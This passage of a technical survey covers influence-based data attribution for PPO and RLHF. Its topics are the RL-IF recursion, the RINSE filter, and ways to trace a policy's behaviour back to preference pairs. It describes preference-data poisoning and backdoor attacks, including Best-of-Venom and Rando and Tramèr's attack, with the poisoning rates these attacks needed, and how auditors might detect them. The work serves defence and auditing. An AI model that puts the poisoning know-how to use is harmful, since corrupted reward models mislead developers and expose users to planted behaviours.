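The sampling effect begins in round $k+1$, when the altered policy writes different responses. Gradients can't pass through a random draw, but they can pass through the probability of the draw. If $P_\beta$ is the distribution of rollouts from a policy with weights $\beta$, then for any function $g$ of a rollout

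$$\nabla_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\beta}[g(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\beta}\big[g(x)\,\nabla_\beta \log P_\beta(x)^\top\big]$$

Taking $g$ to be the gradient of the PPO loss, and replacing the expectation with an average over the minibatch, gives the matrix for the sampling effect:

$$B_t^{(j)} = -\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{x}\nabla_\theta \ell\big(\theta_t^{(j-1)},x\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_t\big(x\mid\theta_t^{(0)}\big)^\top$$

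The full recursion adds the two effects:

$$\Delta_t^{(j)} = \underbrace{A_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(j-1)}}_{\text{optimization effect}} + \underbrace{B_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(0)}}_{\text{sampling effect}}$$

The second term uses $\Delta_t^{(0)}$, the change at the start of the round, because the policy wrote all of the round's responses with those weights. In round $k$ itself the term is zero, since the rollouts already exist. After the last of the $M$ steps in round $T$, the influence score is

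$$\text{RL-IF}(z;f) = \nabla_\theta f(\theta_T)^\top \Delta_T^{(M)}$$

Liu and colleagues call this version RL-IF-full. Dropping every $B_t^{(j)}$ gives RL-IF-opt, which contains only the optimization effect. If every $A_t^{(j)}$ were also the identity matrix, the score would be a dot product of two gradients, much like TracIn.

Liu and colleagues run the recursion backwards, because running it separately for each occurrence would take far too long. They start with the target's gradient at the final weights and multiply it by the same matrices in reverse order. At each step, a rollout's score is the dot product of the resulting vector with that rollout's gradient, so one backward pass scores every occurrence. The pass requires the weights and minibatches of every step, so a developer has to save enough of the run to reconstruct them.

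### Two updates with one parameter

Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ controls how cautious the policy's answers are. The best value is 2 and the target function is $f(\theta) = (\theta-2)^2$, so lower is better and a negative score marks a harmful rollout. The first update ends at $\theta = 3$. One rollout contributed 0.2 to that step, so without it the update would have ended at 2.8. The second update, in the next round, moves $\theta$ three quarters of the way towards 1.

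| Stage | $\theta$ with the rollout | $\theta$ without it | Change in $f$ from removal | RL-IF estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first update | 3.00 | 2.80 | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| After the second, same responses | 1.50 | 1.45 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| After the second, new responses | 1.50 | 1.40 | +0.11 | +0.10 |

After the first update, the policy is too cautious, and the rollout looks harmful because it pushed the policy towards caution. After the second update, the policy is not cautious enough. A quarter of the rollout's push remains, because $A = 1 - 0.75 = 0.25$, and it now brings $\theta$ closer to the best value, so the rollout's score is positive. An auditor who looked only at the first round would have removed a rollout that later helped.

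The last row adds an assumed sampling effect, in which the policy trained without the rollout generates different responses in the second round and training on them lowers $\theta$ by another 0.05. This effect corresponds to $B = 0.25$ and doubles the estimate.

### A bound on the sampling effect

RL-IF-opt is easier to compute, so Liu and colleagues wanted to know how much accuracy it gives up. For a whole round, let $A_t$ be the product of that round's optimization matrices, and let $C_t$ be the matrix that carries a change through the round with both effects included. Over $H$ later rounds, their theorem states that

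$$\Big\lVert \prod_t C_t - \prod_t A_t \Big\rVert \le \big(e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha}-1\big)\prod_t \lVert A_t\rVert, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{L_{\max}}\;\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}$$

The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. $G$ bounds the size of the loss gradients, $\Lambda$ bounds the loss's second derivatives, and $L_{\max}$ bounds how strongly the distribution of rollouts responds to a change in the policy. The theorem also assumes that $\eta_0\Lambda$ is below 1 and that the learning rate is $\eta_0/M$ in the first later round, half of that value in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on.

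With $\alpha = 0.1$ and five rounds, the sampling effect can add at most 30% of the product on the right. With $\alpha = 1$ the limit is about 1,260%, so the bound is very loose. Liu and colleagues say the gap grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds when $\eta_0\Lambda$ is much smaller than 1, but this also requires $\alpha$ to be small. The bound applies to the matrices, not to individual scores, so if a rollout's optimization effect is close to zero, most of its score could still come from sampling.

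Their measurements suggest that the theorem doesn't cover one of their main tests. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, they measured $\Lambda$ at about 2,400. The learning rate was 0.0001 and each round made 20 passes over the data, so $M$ was at least 20 and $\eta_0$ at least 0.002. $\eta_0\Lambda$ was therefore at least 4.8, so experiments have to justify ignoring the sampling effect on Ant.

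### Predicted and measured effects

Liu and colleagues also evaluated RL-IF with the subset-removal test on which TracIn did poorly. The test used Ant and HalfCheetah, another simulated robot. They drew new rollouts after each removal and computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects. On FrozenLake, the small grid from the previous section, they instead removed single records and computed an ordinary linear correlation.

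| Score | Ant (LDS) | HalfCheetah (LDS) | FrozenLake (single records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.063 | not reported |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.538 |
| RL-IF-opt | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.461 |
| RL-IF-full | 0.192 | 0.218 | 0.687 |

RL-IF does better than TracIn on average on both robots, but the evidence is thin. There were three seeds, and the gap on each robot is between one and two standard errors if we treat the reported errors as independent. The correlations are also low. A rank correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the measured ranks.

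In supervised learning, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiated exactly through whole training runs and reached correlations of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a 2-billion-parameter language model when 1% of the data was removed. Earlier methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on the language model. RL-IF is closer to those earlier methods, but its task is harder because the PPO test let the policy draw new rollouts after each removal, while *MAGIC* fixed all randomness in training.

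Both LDS tests cover only two consecutive rounds. Liu and colleagues followed single records over one to five rounds, but they held the later rollouts fixed. Under that condition, RL-IF agreed closely with retraining, and the agreement declined slowly as the number of rounds grew, while TracIn did well for only one round. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* also reports a strong correlation with fixed rollouts. An auditor usually wants to know a record's effect in a real run, where the later rollouts would have changed too. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), replaying a fixed log can't in general recover that effect.

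The sampling term made no difference on the two robots. One possible reason is that each rollout contributes to $B$ in proportion to its advantage at the start of a round, so positive and negative contributions offset one another. The term that Liu and colleagues tested is also incomplete. They replace $\log P_t$ with the log probability of a single action in a given state, which ignores that an altered policy reaches different states. Their recursion also holds the KL penalty's reference point fixed. Their version of PPO penalises distance from the policy at the start of each round, and an earlier change would have shifted that policy too. The near-identical scores therefore show that this approximation adds nothing on the robots, but the true sampling effect could be larger.

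On FrozenLake the sampling term did seem to help, and without it RL-IF had a lower average correlation than TracIn. The standard errors are large (about 0.16 for both TracIn and RL-IF-opt), so the order of the three methods could change with more seeds. Liu and colleagues link the result to FrozenLake's higher learning rate and much smaller second derivatives. They compare tasks by the ratio $\eta\sqrt{L_{\max}}/\Lambda$, which is about 18,000 times larger on FrozenLake than on Ant. The ratio is a rule of thumb and doesn't follow from the theorem, whose bound gets looser as $\Lambda$ grows. They leave open when the sampling effect dominates.

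### Plain gradient descent and Adam

The recursion describes plain gradient descent, but Liu and colleagues trained both robots with Adam, whose steps depend on running averages of past gradients. Removing a rollout changes those averages and so alters later steps, an effect that the matrices $A$ and $B$ don't include.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this mismatch in supervised training with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It compared scores derived for plain gradient descent with scores that follow AdamW's actual updates. Each set of scores was evaluated by its rank correlation with the measured effect of leaving an example out of one step.

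| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every setting, sometimes doubling the correlation. Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, also found that scores based on plain gradient descent correlate at only about 0.11 with true contributions under Adam. The same correction might improve RL-IF, but nobody has yet derived it for reinforcement learning, and it would leave other errors in place. Even with AdamW's updates, Deng and colleagues' scores became less accurate at higher learning rates and for examples with many training steps still to follow. Those errors are a particular problem for an auditor tracing a behaviour that emerged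 early in a long run.

The FrozenLake experiment had the highest correlations and used plain gradient descent. That fits the optimizer explanation, but FrozenLake is also a far simpler task, and the test there removed single records instead of subsets.

### Filtering several rounds at once

Liu and colleagues turned RL-IF-opt into a filter called RINSE, which works on a window of several rounds:

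1. Run PPO for up to five rounds, stopping early if the average reward falls.
2. Score everything collected in the window by its influence on the policy at the end of the window.
3. Discard a set share of the negatively scored data, starting with the lowest scores.
4. Return to the weights from the start of the window and train again on what remains.

Step 4 trains on responses that a slightly different policy generated, so RINSE limits drift during retraining by measuring its KL penalty from the retrained policies instead of the first-pass policies. Windows longer than about five rounds brought no further benefit.

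The table compares RINSE with IIF, the one-round filter. It shows the rollouts and computing time each method needed to match or come close to standard PPO's best performance, as a percentage of what standard PPO needed.

| Task | Rollouts, IIF | Rollouts, RINSE | Time, IIF | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86.3 | 74.9 | 110.2 | 103.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 57.7 | 45.4 | 75.0 | 63.9 |
| LunarLander | 52.6 | 49.8 | 76.1 | 89.9 |
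| BipedalWalker | 74.8 | 47.1 | 94.9 | 67.9 |
| Hopper | 72.2 | 63.9 | 94.5 | 88.9 |
| FrozenLake | 64.2 | 53.5 | 133.4 | 116.3 |

Liu and colleagues report that RINSE needed 42.8% fewer rollouts than standard PPO on average. The reduction in running time was smaller, because scoring and retraining made each round take 62% to 128% longer. On Ant and FrozenLake, RINSE took longer than standard PPO.

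Some of the gain may come from how RINSE chooses its windows. When the researchers fixed the window length instead of ending each window when reward fell, training on Ant and BipedalWalker became slow and erratic. So RINSE's advantage in peak reward on Ant (1,643 against 734 for standard PPO) can't be credited entirely to better scores. The amount of data discarded also mattered on HalfCheetah, where removing at least half of the negatively scored data produced a worse policy than no filtering.

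### Evidence from language models

For the language model test, Liu and colleagues used the same kind of toxicity task as Hu and colleagues, again with GPT-Neo 2.7B. Each of the 300 rounds had 64 responses of 30 tokens. RINSE looked ahead only two rounds and discarded 10%. It reduced toxicity on test prompts more than three times as fast as standard PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF, even though each round took about 1.5 times as long as a standard one. At the same level of toxicity, its text was at least as fluent and varied as standard PPO's by several automatic measures.

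The comparison with IIF isn't entirely fair, because IIF also discarded 10% of the rollouts, while Hu and colleagues discarded about half in their own experiment. The toxicity scores on the test prompts also come from the Danish classifier that Hu and colleagues used. The training reward, which came from a different, English classifier, improved faster with RINSE too.

Liu and colleagues used no clipping in this experiment. The derivative of the clipped loss jumps at some points, and a method based on small changes handles these jumps badly. Many RLHF pipelines do use clipping, and it is not known how well RL-IF scores work there. They also did not remove groups of GPT-Neo's rollouts and retrain to see whether the scores predicted the result. Faster training suggests that the discarded rollouts were worse than average, which is a much weaker claim than that the model learned a given behaviour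 from a given rollout.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested that stronger claim with other scores. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", he trained it on the same association with GRPO. Some early rollouts containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus. A good method could have traced the behaviour to these rollouts, because in a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the bonus rollouts and retraining had cut the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

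The gradient scores mostly failed to find it. Ranking training steps by gradient size, with no target function, matched or beat the best targeted score on two of three seeds. When Nautiyal ranked individual responses to the same prompt and corrected for fluency, the AUC was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three seeds. The second seed's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when he used a fresh set of responses from the same checkpoint. He didn't test RL-IF, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare it with gradient size, though that comparison would be easy to add.

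Nautiyal found that, on all three seeds, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens pointed in the same direction as a target built from the model's own responses. A target made by putting the word at the start of an artificial reply showed no such alignment, and on one seed it pointed the opposite way. An auditor should therefore build the target from responses the model actually gave.

The toxicity experiment had no preference pairs to trace because GPT-Neo's reward came from a fixed classifier. Extending RL-IF to preference pairs would take more than adding another step to the recursion. RL-LOO removes one rollout from one minibatch and traces the effects while the reward function stays the same. Removing a preference pair would change the reward model, and therefore the score of every rollout from the first round onwards.

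## Tracing a policy's behaviour back to preference pairs

Influence functions measure how a preference pair changes the reward model, while rollout scores assume a fixed reward function. Researchers have mostly studied the two methods separately. Hu and colleagues, for instance, call the selection of preference data for reward models "orthogonal" to their work on PPO. An auditor who suspects that a preference pair caused a policy's behaviour has to connect the two methods.

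### The chain from pair to behaviour

Suppose a developer gives pair $z_i$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the reward model's loss. The reward model ends up with slightly different weights $\phi$ and gives the policy's responses slightly different scores $r$. PPO then produces slightly different policy weights $\theta$, which change the target function $f$. The chain rule multiplies these effects:

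$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = \nabla_\theta f^\top\;\frac{d\theta}{dr}\;\frac{dr}{d\phi}\;\frac{d\phi}{d\varepsilon}$$

| Link | Meaning | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| $d\phi/d\varepsilon$ | How the pair changes the reward model's weights | Influence functions, as $-H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\ell_i$ |
| $dr/d\phi$ | How those weights change the score of each response | One reward-model gradient per response |
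| $d\theta/dr$ | How the trained policy changes when the scores change | Missing |
| $\nabla_\theta f$ | How the policy's weights change the behaviour | One policy gradient, or an average over sampled responses |

RL-IF comes close to the missing link, but it follows a change that enters at a single minibatch. A change in the reward model would enter at every step, so the recursion of Liu and colleagues would need a third term besides the optimization and sampling effects:

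$$\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{d\hat A(x)}{d\varepsilon}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)$$

The new term is the change in each rollout $x$'s contribution to the policy update when its advantage changes. It applies at the start of a round, before any clipping. This extension is only a proposal. It would need a saved record of the whole run and would inherit RL-IF's errors with clipping, Adam and long training.

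### The missing link for an ideal policy

If PPO found the best possible policy, there would be no need to follow the training run. The policy that maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence has a known form, which *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) gives for each step of a sequence. For a whole response it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

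where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result and numbers below are an original calculation from this formula, not findings from a published attribution study.

Let $h(x,y)$ be the rate at which a response's reward changes with $\varepsilon$. The reference model stays fixed, so taking logs and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\log\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(h(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[h(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

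The average on the right comes from $Z(x)$. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) proves a related result for multi-step decisions, where the gradient of the best achievable value equals the average reward gradient along the best policy's path.

Now let $u(x,y)$ measure the behaviour, for example 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let $f$ be its average over prompts and responses. Multiplying the last equation by $\pi^*(y\mid x)\,u(x,y)$ and summing over responses gives

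$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}\big(u(x,y),\,h(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

So the change in a behaviour equals its covariance with the change in reward, divided by the penalty strength. If a pair raises the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, the covariance is zero and the policy doesn't change. The behaviour becomes more common when responses that show it gain more reward, on average, than the policy's other responses to the same prompt.

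For a yes-or-no behaviour with probability $p$ on a given prompt, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the average reward change for responses with the behaviour minus the average for those without it. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and only responses with the behaviour gain reward, all by the same amount.

| Starting probability | Rate of increase, $p(1-p)/\beta$ | Probability after +0.01 reward | Probability after +0.5 reward |
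|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.011 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 2.1 | 0.321 | 0.98 |

A small reward increase has about 21 times as much effect on the common behaviour as on the rare one. The last column uses the exact formula, in which a reward increase of $\delta$ multiplies the odds by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. A straight-line estimate from the rates gives 0.06 in the first row and 1.35, which is impossible for a probability, in the second. The covariance is therefore suitable for ranking single pairs, whose effects are tiny, but can be badly wrong for a large group of poisoned pairs.

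The exponential also suggests why Rando and Tramèr's attack corrupted the reward model when 0.5% of the preference data was poisoned, but affected the policy only at around 5%. In an invented example, the reference model gives a harmful response with probability 0.0001. If a poisoned reward model scores that response 0.2 above the safe one, the ideal policy gives it with probability 0.0007. If the gap is 1.0, the probability is 0.69. Both reward models rank the harmful response higher, so measuring their accuracy would not distinguish them. Rando and Tramèr's policies were not ideal in this sense, so the example is only an illustration.

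### Where real PPO departs from the ideal

Clipping limits how fast the policy changes. With the usual clip range of 0.2, PPO stops pushing up the probability of a one-token response in a given round once that probability has grown by 20%. At that pace, going from 0.01 to 0.30 takes about 19 rounds. Developers may stop training before the policy has stopped changing, and then both the length of training and $\beta$ affect the outcome.

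Rare responses are also harder for PPO to reinforce. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) derives the gradient for a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every response to every prompt. Each parameter's gradient is the response's probability times the amount by which its reward, after the KL penalty, exceeds the average. With the same excess reward, a response with probability 0.01 has a thirtieth of the gradient of one with probability 0.30. A response with probability 0.0001 appears on average once in 10,000 rollouts, and PPO can't reinforce a response that the policy never generates. The ideal formula doesn't include this limit, so reward can raise the odds of any response that the reference model could produce, however rare.

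Errors in the value model (the critic) matter too, because PPO relies on that model's prediction, while the ideal formula subtracts the average reward change exactly. Unlike a tabular policy, a language model also shares its weights across prompts, so learning a response to one prompt changes its responses to others.

Some of these departures affect the predicted size of an effect more than the ranking of pairs. Using the wrong $\beta$ multiplies every pair's score by the same number, which leaves the order unchanged, but errors that differ between prompts or responses can change it.

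An auditor could check how close a real policy is to the ideal. For any two responses to the same prompt, the ideal policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, two responses whose rewards differ by 0.3 should have log ratios that differ by 3. If the log ratios of such pairs sampled from the policy differ by only 1 on average, the policy has moved a third as far as the formula assumes, and 0.3 would be a better value for $\beta$. If the log ratios show no clear relation to reward, the auditor shouldn't use the covariance formula.

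### How an effect on the reward model grows

The covariance depends on how much extra reward the behaviour gets and how often the policy already shows it. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measures both in an attack without a trigger. The attack aims to make a model mention a chosen entity, such as Coca Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light. The paper tests 24 cases, covering every combination of six entities, two sentiments and two public preference datasets. The added pairs amounted to 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of the other.

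The poisoned reward models preferred the planted kind of response to the original chosen response in 80% to 95% of test pairs, averaged by dataset and sentiment. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, so a standard evaluation would not have detected the poisoning.

For the reinforcement learning stage, Baumgärtner and colleagues used Best-of-N instead of PPO. The policy generates 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the policy trains on the selected responses. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, where success meant that the planted behaviour was becoming more common and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked responses. When the planted sentiment was positive, that share reached 95% or more for all six entities on one dataset and four of the six on the other. Negative sentiment was harder to plant, and in five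 cases the share was still 3% or less.

These percentages count only the top-ranked response to each prompt, so they can overstate how often a user who gets a single response would see the planted behaviour. If the reward model always ranked that behaviour first, a policy that showed it in 9% of its responses would show it in 95% of the top-ranked ones.

The same arithmetic shows why the starting frequency matters. If the reward model always prefers the planted behaviour, one round of selection raises its share from 0.1% of responses to 3% of the winners, from 1% to 28%, and from 5.3% to 82%. In the experiment, the attack succeeded whenever the policy showed the behaviour in more than 5.3% of its responses before reinforcement learning. How strongly the reward model preferred the behaviour also correlated with the final result, and the correlation grew with each round. Successful attacks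 generally needed a reward model that preferred the planted response at least 82.8% of the time, though one succeeded at 71.4%. An auditor who compares reward-model influence with behaviour after one round may therefore underestimate how well that influence predicts the final policy.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also included planted responses in supervised fine-tuning, so the added pairs could affect the policy without going through the reward model. To see how much the poisoned reward model contributed, they had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned policy's responses. The clean model picked few responses with the planted behaviour early on, and picked them more often only once most responses contained it. Some of the pairs' apparent effect on rewards may therefore be their effect on the starting policy. The researchers expect PPO to be vulnerable too, but they didn't test it.

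### What theory can prove for simple policies

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) mathematically trace the whole chain from preference pairs to trained policy. They study how many pairs an attacker must add to a dataset to bring the trained policy within a chosen distance of a target policy. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the policy is log-linear, meaning that its log probabilities are a weighted sum of features minus a normalising term. They also assume that the attacker knows the environment and can find responses with whatever feature differences the attack needs.

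With no KL penalty, their upper bound on the number of pairs grows with the number of possible states and actions. With a penalty, the bound depends on $\beta$ and on how far the target policy is from the reference model. The main term is proportional to

$$\beta^2\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\dagger\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \epsilon'\big)^2$$

where $\pi^\dagger$ is the target policy and $\epsilon'$ the permitted error. The bound also contains a term that grows in proportion to the size of the existing dataset. Both the main term and the covariance result imply that a stronger penalty makes the policy harder to move. But this is an upper bound, so an attacker might need far fewer pairs.

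Nika and colleagues also compare the pipeline with DPO, and their result runs against Pathmanathan and colleagues' suggestion that two-stage training makes PPO more robust. The farther the target policy is from the reference model, the less susceptible DPO becomes relative to RLHF. However, their lower bound for DPO is informative only if

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\big)^2 > \bar n$$

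where $\lambda$ is the strength of an extra penalty on the policy's parameters and $\bar n$ is the number of existing pairs. For the 42,537 pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data and a $\lambda$ of 1, the distance between the two parameter vectors would have to exceed about 109. In this setting, a change of that size can shift the log odds between two responses by as much as 218, when a shift of 9 already makes one response 8,000 times as likely relative to the other. The comparison is therefore of little use for a dataset of this size, unless $\lambda$ is much larger.

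The theory gives the number of pairs needed for an attack but doesn't rank the pairs already in a dataset. It also covers only added pairs, and Nika and colleagues leave flipped labels to future work. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses flipped labels, but for DPO. It builds on the cancellation derived earlier, which means that flipping a label changes the gradient by the same amount whatever the margin. That helps trace the reward model back to preference pairs, but not the policy back to the reward model.

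### Using the reward model's loss in place of the policy's

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tried to attribute changes in PPO-trained language models to preference pairs. They used three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Llama. They first trained each model with SFT on the chosen responses from about 100,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs, then applied PPO and DPO separately. All the PPO runs used the same existing 6-billion-parameter reward model, which ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly.

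Averaged over the four models and both methods, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 25%, and leaks of private information rose by 12%. Performance on an ethics test improved by 31%, and toxicity hardly changed. SFT caused most of the increase in stereotyping and most of the loss of truthfulness, while the privacy leaks came mainly from PPO and DPO. Tracing the stereotyping through the reward model would therefore mostly examine the wrong stage. An auditor should first compare the model before and after each stage, which takes far less work than any attribution method.

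Li and colleagues considered it impossible to attribute PPO's changes directly on the language model, so they replaced the policy's loss with the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss. Each of their test examples is a pair of responses to a benchmark prompt, one from the model before PPO and one from the model after it. They used DataInf to estimate how each preference pair affects the reward model's loss on these test pairs. The method therefore evaluates the reward model on text that the policy wrote, rather than on a validation set of existing human comparisons.

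The choice of loss causes a problem, though, because it gives little weight to test pairs whose chosen response already scores much higher. If PPO's later response scores 4 points above the earlier one, the pair's weight is 0.02 when the later response counts as chosen and 0.98 when the earlier one does. With the lower weight, the prompts on which PPO gained the most reward hardly count. The paper describes the earlier response as the chosen one, but its interpretation of the scores only works if the later response is chosen. Anyone who reuses the method should settle this order first, because it changes both the signs and the weights.

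Li and colleagues compute a contribution score for each training stage by dividing every pair's score by the largest absolute score and averaging the results. One outlier can change this average drastically. If 1,000 pairs each have a score of 1, the contribution score is 1, but adding a single pair with a score of 100 reduces it to 0.011. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small contribution score often means a few pairs dominate. The contribution score therefore can't show how much PPO contributed to a behaviour.

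The evidence that the individual scores are right is weak. The researchers compared the contribution scores with benchmark trends, checked some pairs that looked harmful to a human reader, and report that the results mostly matched. They didn't remove the highest-scoring pairs and retrain. They also approximated their fully fine-tuned models with rank-4 LoRA matrices, which may discard part of what training changed. Their theoretical argument for using DataInf here relies on the losses being convex, but the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the margin, not in the weights of a neural network.

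### Differentiating through both stages

Bilevel optimization offers a more direct way to fill the gap. An inner problem trains the policy on a reward, and an outer problem adjusts that reward so that the trained policy does well on some goal. Solving the outer problem requires the derivative of the trained policy with respect to the reward model's weights, which combines the missing derivative of the policy with respect to the reward with $dr/d\phi$.

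*Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this derivative with the same mathematics that gives influence functions. If $L$ is the inner loss and policy training has reached a minimum, then

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\phi} = -K^{-1}M, \qquad K = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta^2}, \qquad M = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}$$

Combining it with the influence function for the reward model gives a score for each preference pair:

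$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = \nabla_\theta f^\top K^{-1}M\,H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\ell_i$$

For a language model, an auditor would have to approximate both inverse matrices. The formula also requires $K$ to be invertible. Even for a tabular policy it isn't, because adding the same constant to the parameters of every response to a prompt leaves the policy unchanged. Damping can fix that, as it does for reward models, but it adds another approximation.

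The assumption that training has reached a minimum is harder to defend. *From Data to Rewards* (2025) considers it plausible with a modern optimizer such as Adam, but it is riskier for PPO, which often stops while the policy is still changing. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) bounds the error when the trained policy falls short of the ideal one. The bound has $1-\gamma$ in its denominator, so it becomes infinite at the discount of 1 that RLHF normally uses.

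*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) describes an alternative, iterative differentiation, which follows the inner training run step by step and doesn't require it to converge. Adding the reward term to RL-IF would be a version of this. The paper also identifies a problem with the implicit formula in constrained problems. When several policies are equally good, the derivative depends on which one training finds.

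*PARL* (2023) is a bilevel method for RLHF that accounts for how the alignment objective depends on data the policy generates. Its error provably shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ iterations. It aims to train a better policy rather than score individual preference pairs, and its experiments use robotics control tasks. An auditor could use its derivatives, but would still have to add the link from the pairs to the reward model and show that the result works on a language model.

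### Measuring reward influence on the policy's own responses

The covariance result suggests a simpler method that needs no derivatives of the policy. This is a proposal, and none of the studies discussed here tests it. It keeps the influence functions of Min and colleagues but replaces their validation pairs with responses from the trained policy:

1. Collect prompts on which the suspicious behaviour sometimes appears, and sample several responses to each from the trained policy.
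2. Mark each response for the behaviour, which gives $u(x,y)$.
3. Compute the reward model's gradient for each response, and take the covariance between $u$ and these gradients within each prompt.
4. Average over prompts, divide by $\beta$ to get a vector $v$, and score each preference pair as $-v^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\ell_i$.

A positive score means giving the pair more weight would make the behaviour more common. With 50 prompts and 16 responses to each, the auditor needs to compute 800 reward-model gradients, which is little work compared with computing gradients for 100,000 preference pairs.

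| Method | Input besides the pairs and reward model | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model loss on responses from before and after PPO | Two responses per test prompt | One gradient per preference pair and an approximate inverse Hessian | Leaves out how PPO turns rewards into behaviour; depends on which response counts as chosen |
| Bilevel differentiation | The policy and its training loss, or a record of the run | A second inverse Hessian, or a backward pass through all of PPO | Assumes convergence, or has to follow sampling and clipping |
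| Covariance on the policy's own responses | Several marked responses per prompt, and $\beta$ | About the same as the first method | Assumes an ideal policy; finds nothing where the behaviour never varies |

The last weakness can occur in a successful attack. If the policy now gives harmful answers to 99% of triggered prompts, $p(1-p)/\beta$ is only 0.099, the same as when it gave them 1% of the time. At 100% the covariance is zero, even though the poisoned pairs caused the behaviour. The auditor can avoid the shrinking factor by using the log odds of the behaviour as the target function. For a single prompt,

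$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\bar h_1-\bar h_0}{\beta}$$

where $\bar h_1$ and $\bar h_0$ are the average reward changes for responses with and without the behaviour. This still requires examples of both kinds. If the policy no longer produces one of them, an earlier checkpoint or the reference model might, though the result is then no longer exact.

Rare behaviours are also easy to miss when sampling. A behaviour with a probability of 0.01 per response has only a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 responses. Concentrating samples on a few prompts that provoke it should work better than spreading the same number over ordinary prompts.

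For a group of suspicious pairs, the auditor can avoid the straight-line approximation by retraining only the reward model without them. Let $\delta_j$ be the new score of saved response $j$ minus its old score. For an ideal policy, the behaviour's new average on that prompt is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_j u_j\,e^{\delta_j/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{\delta_j/\beta}}$$

This reweighting needs no new PPO run, but it can only use responses that the auditor has already sampled. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response whose score rises by 0.5 gets 148 times the weight of one whose score stays the same, so a few responses can determine the whole estimate. If the retrained reward model mainly favours responses that the old policy almost never generated, reweighting the saved responses cannot show what the new policy would do.

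## Finding poisoned pairs when the trigger is unknown

All the scores described so far require a target function, and an auditor can't write one without knowing what the model does wrong. A backdoored policy behaves almost normally until the trigger appears in the prompt, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour that needs tracing.

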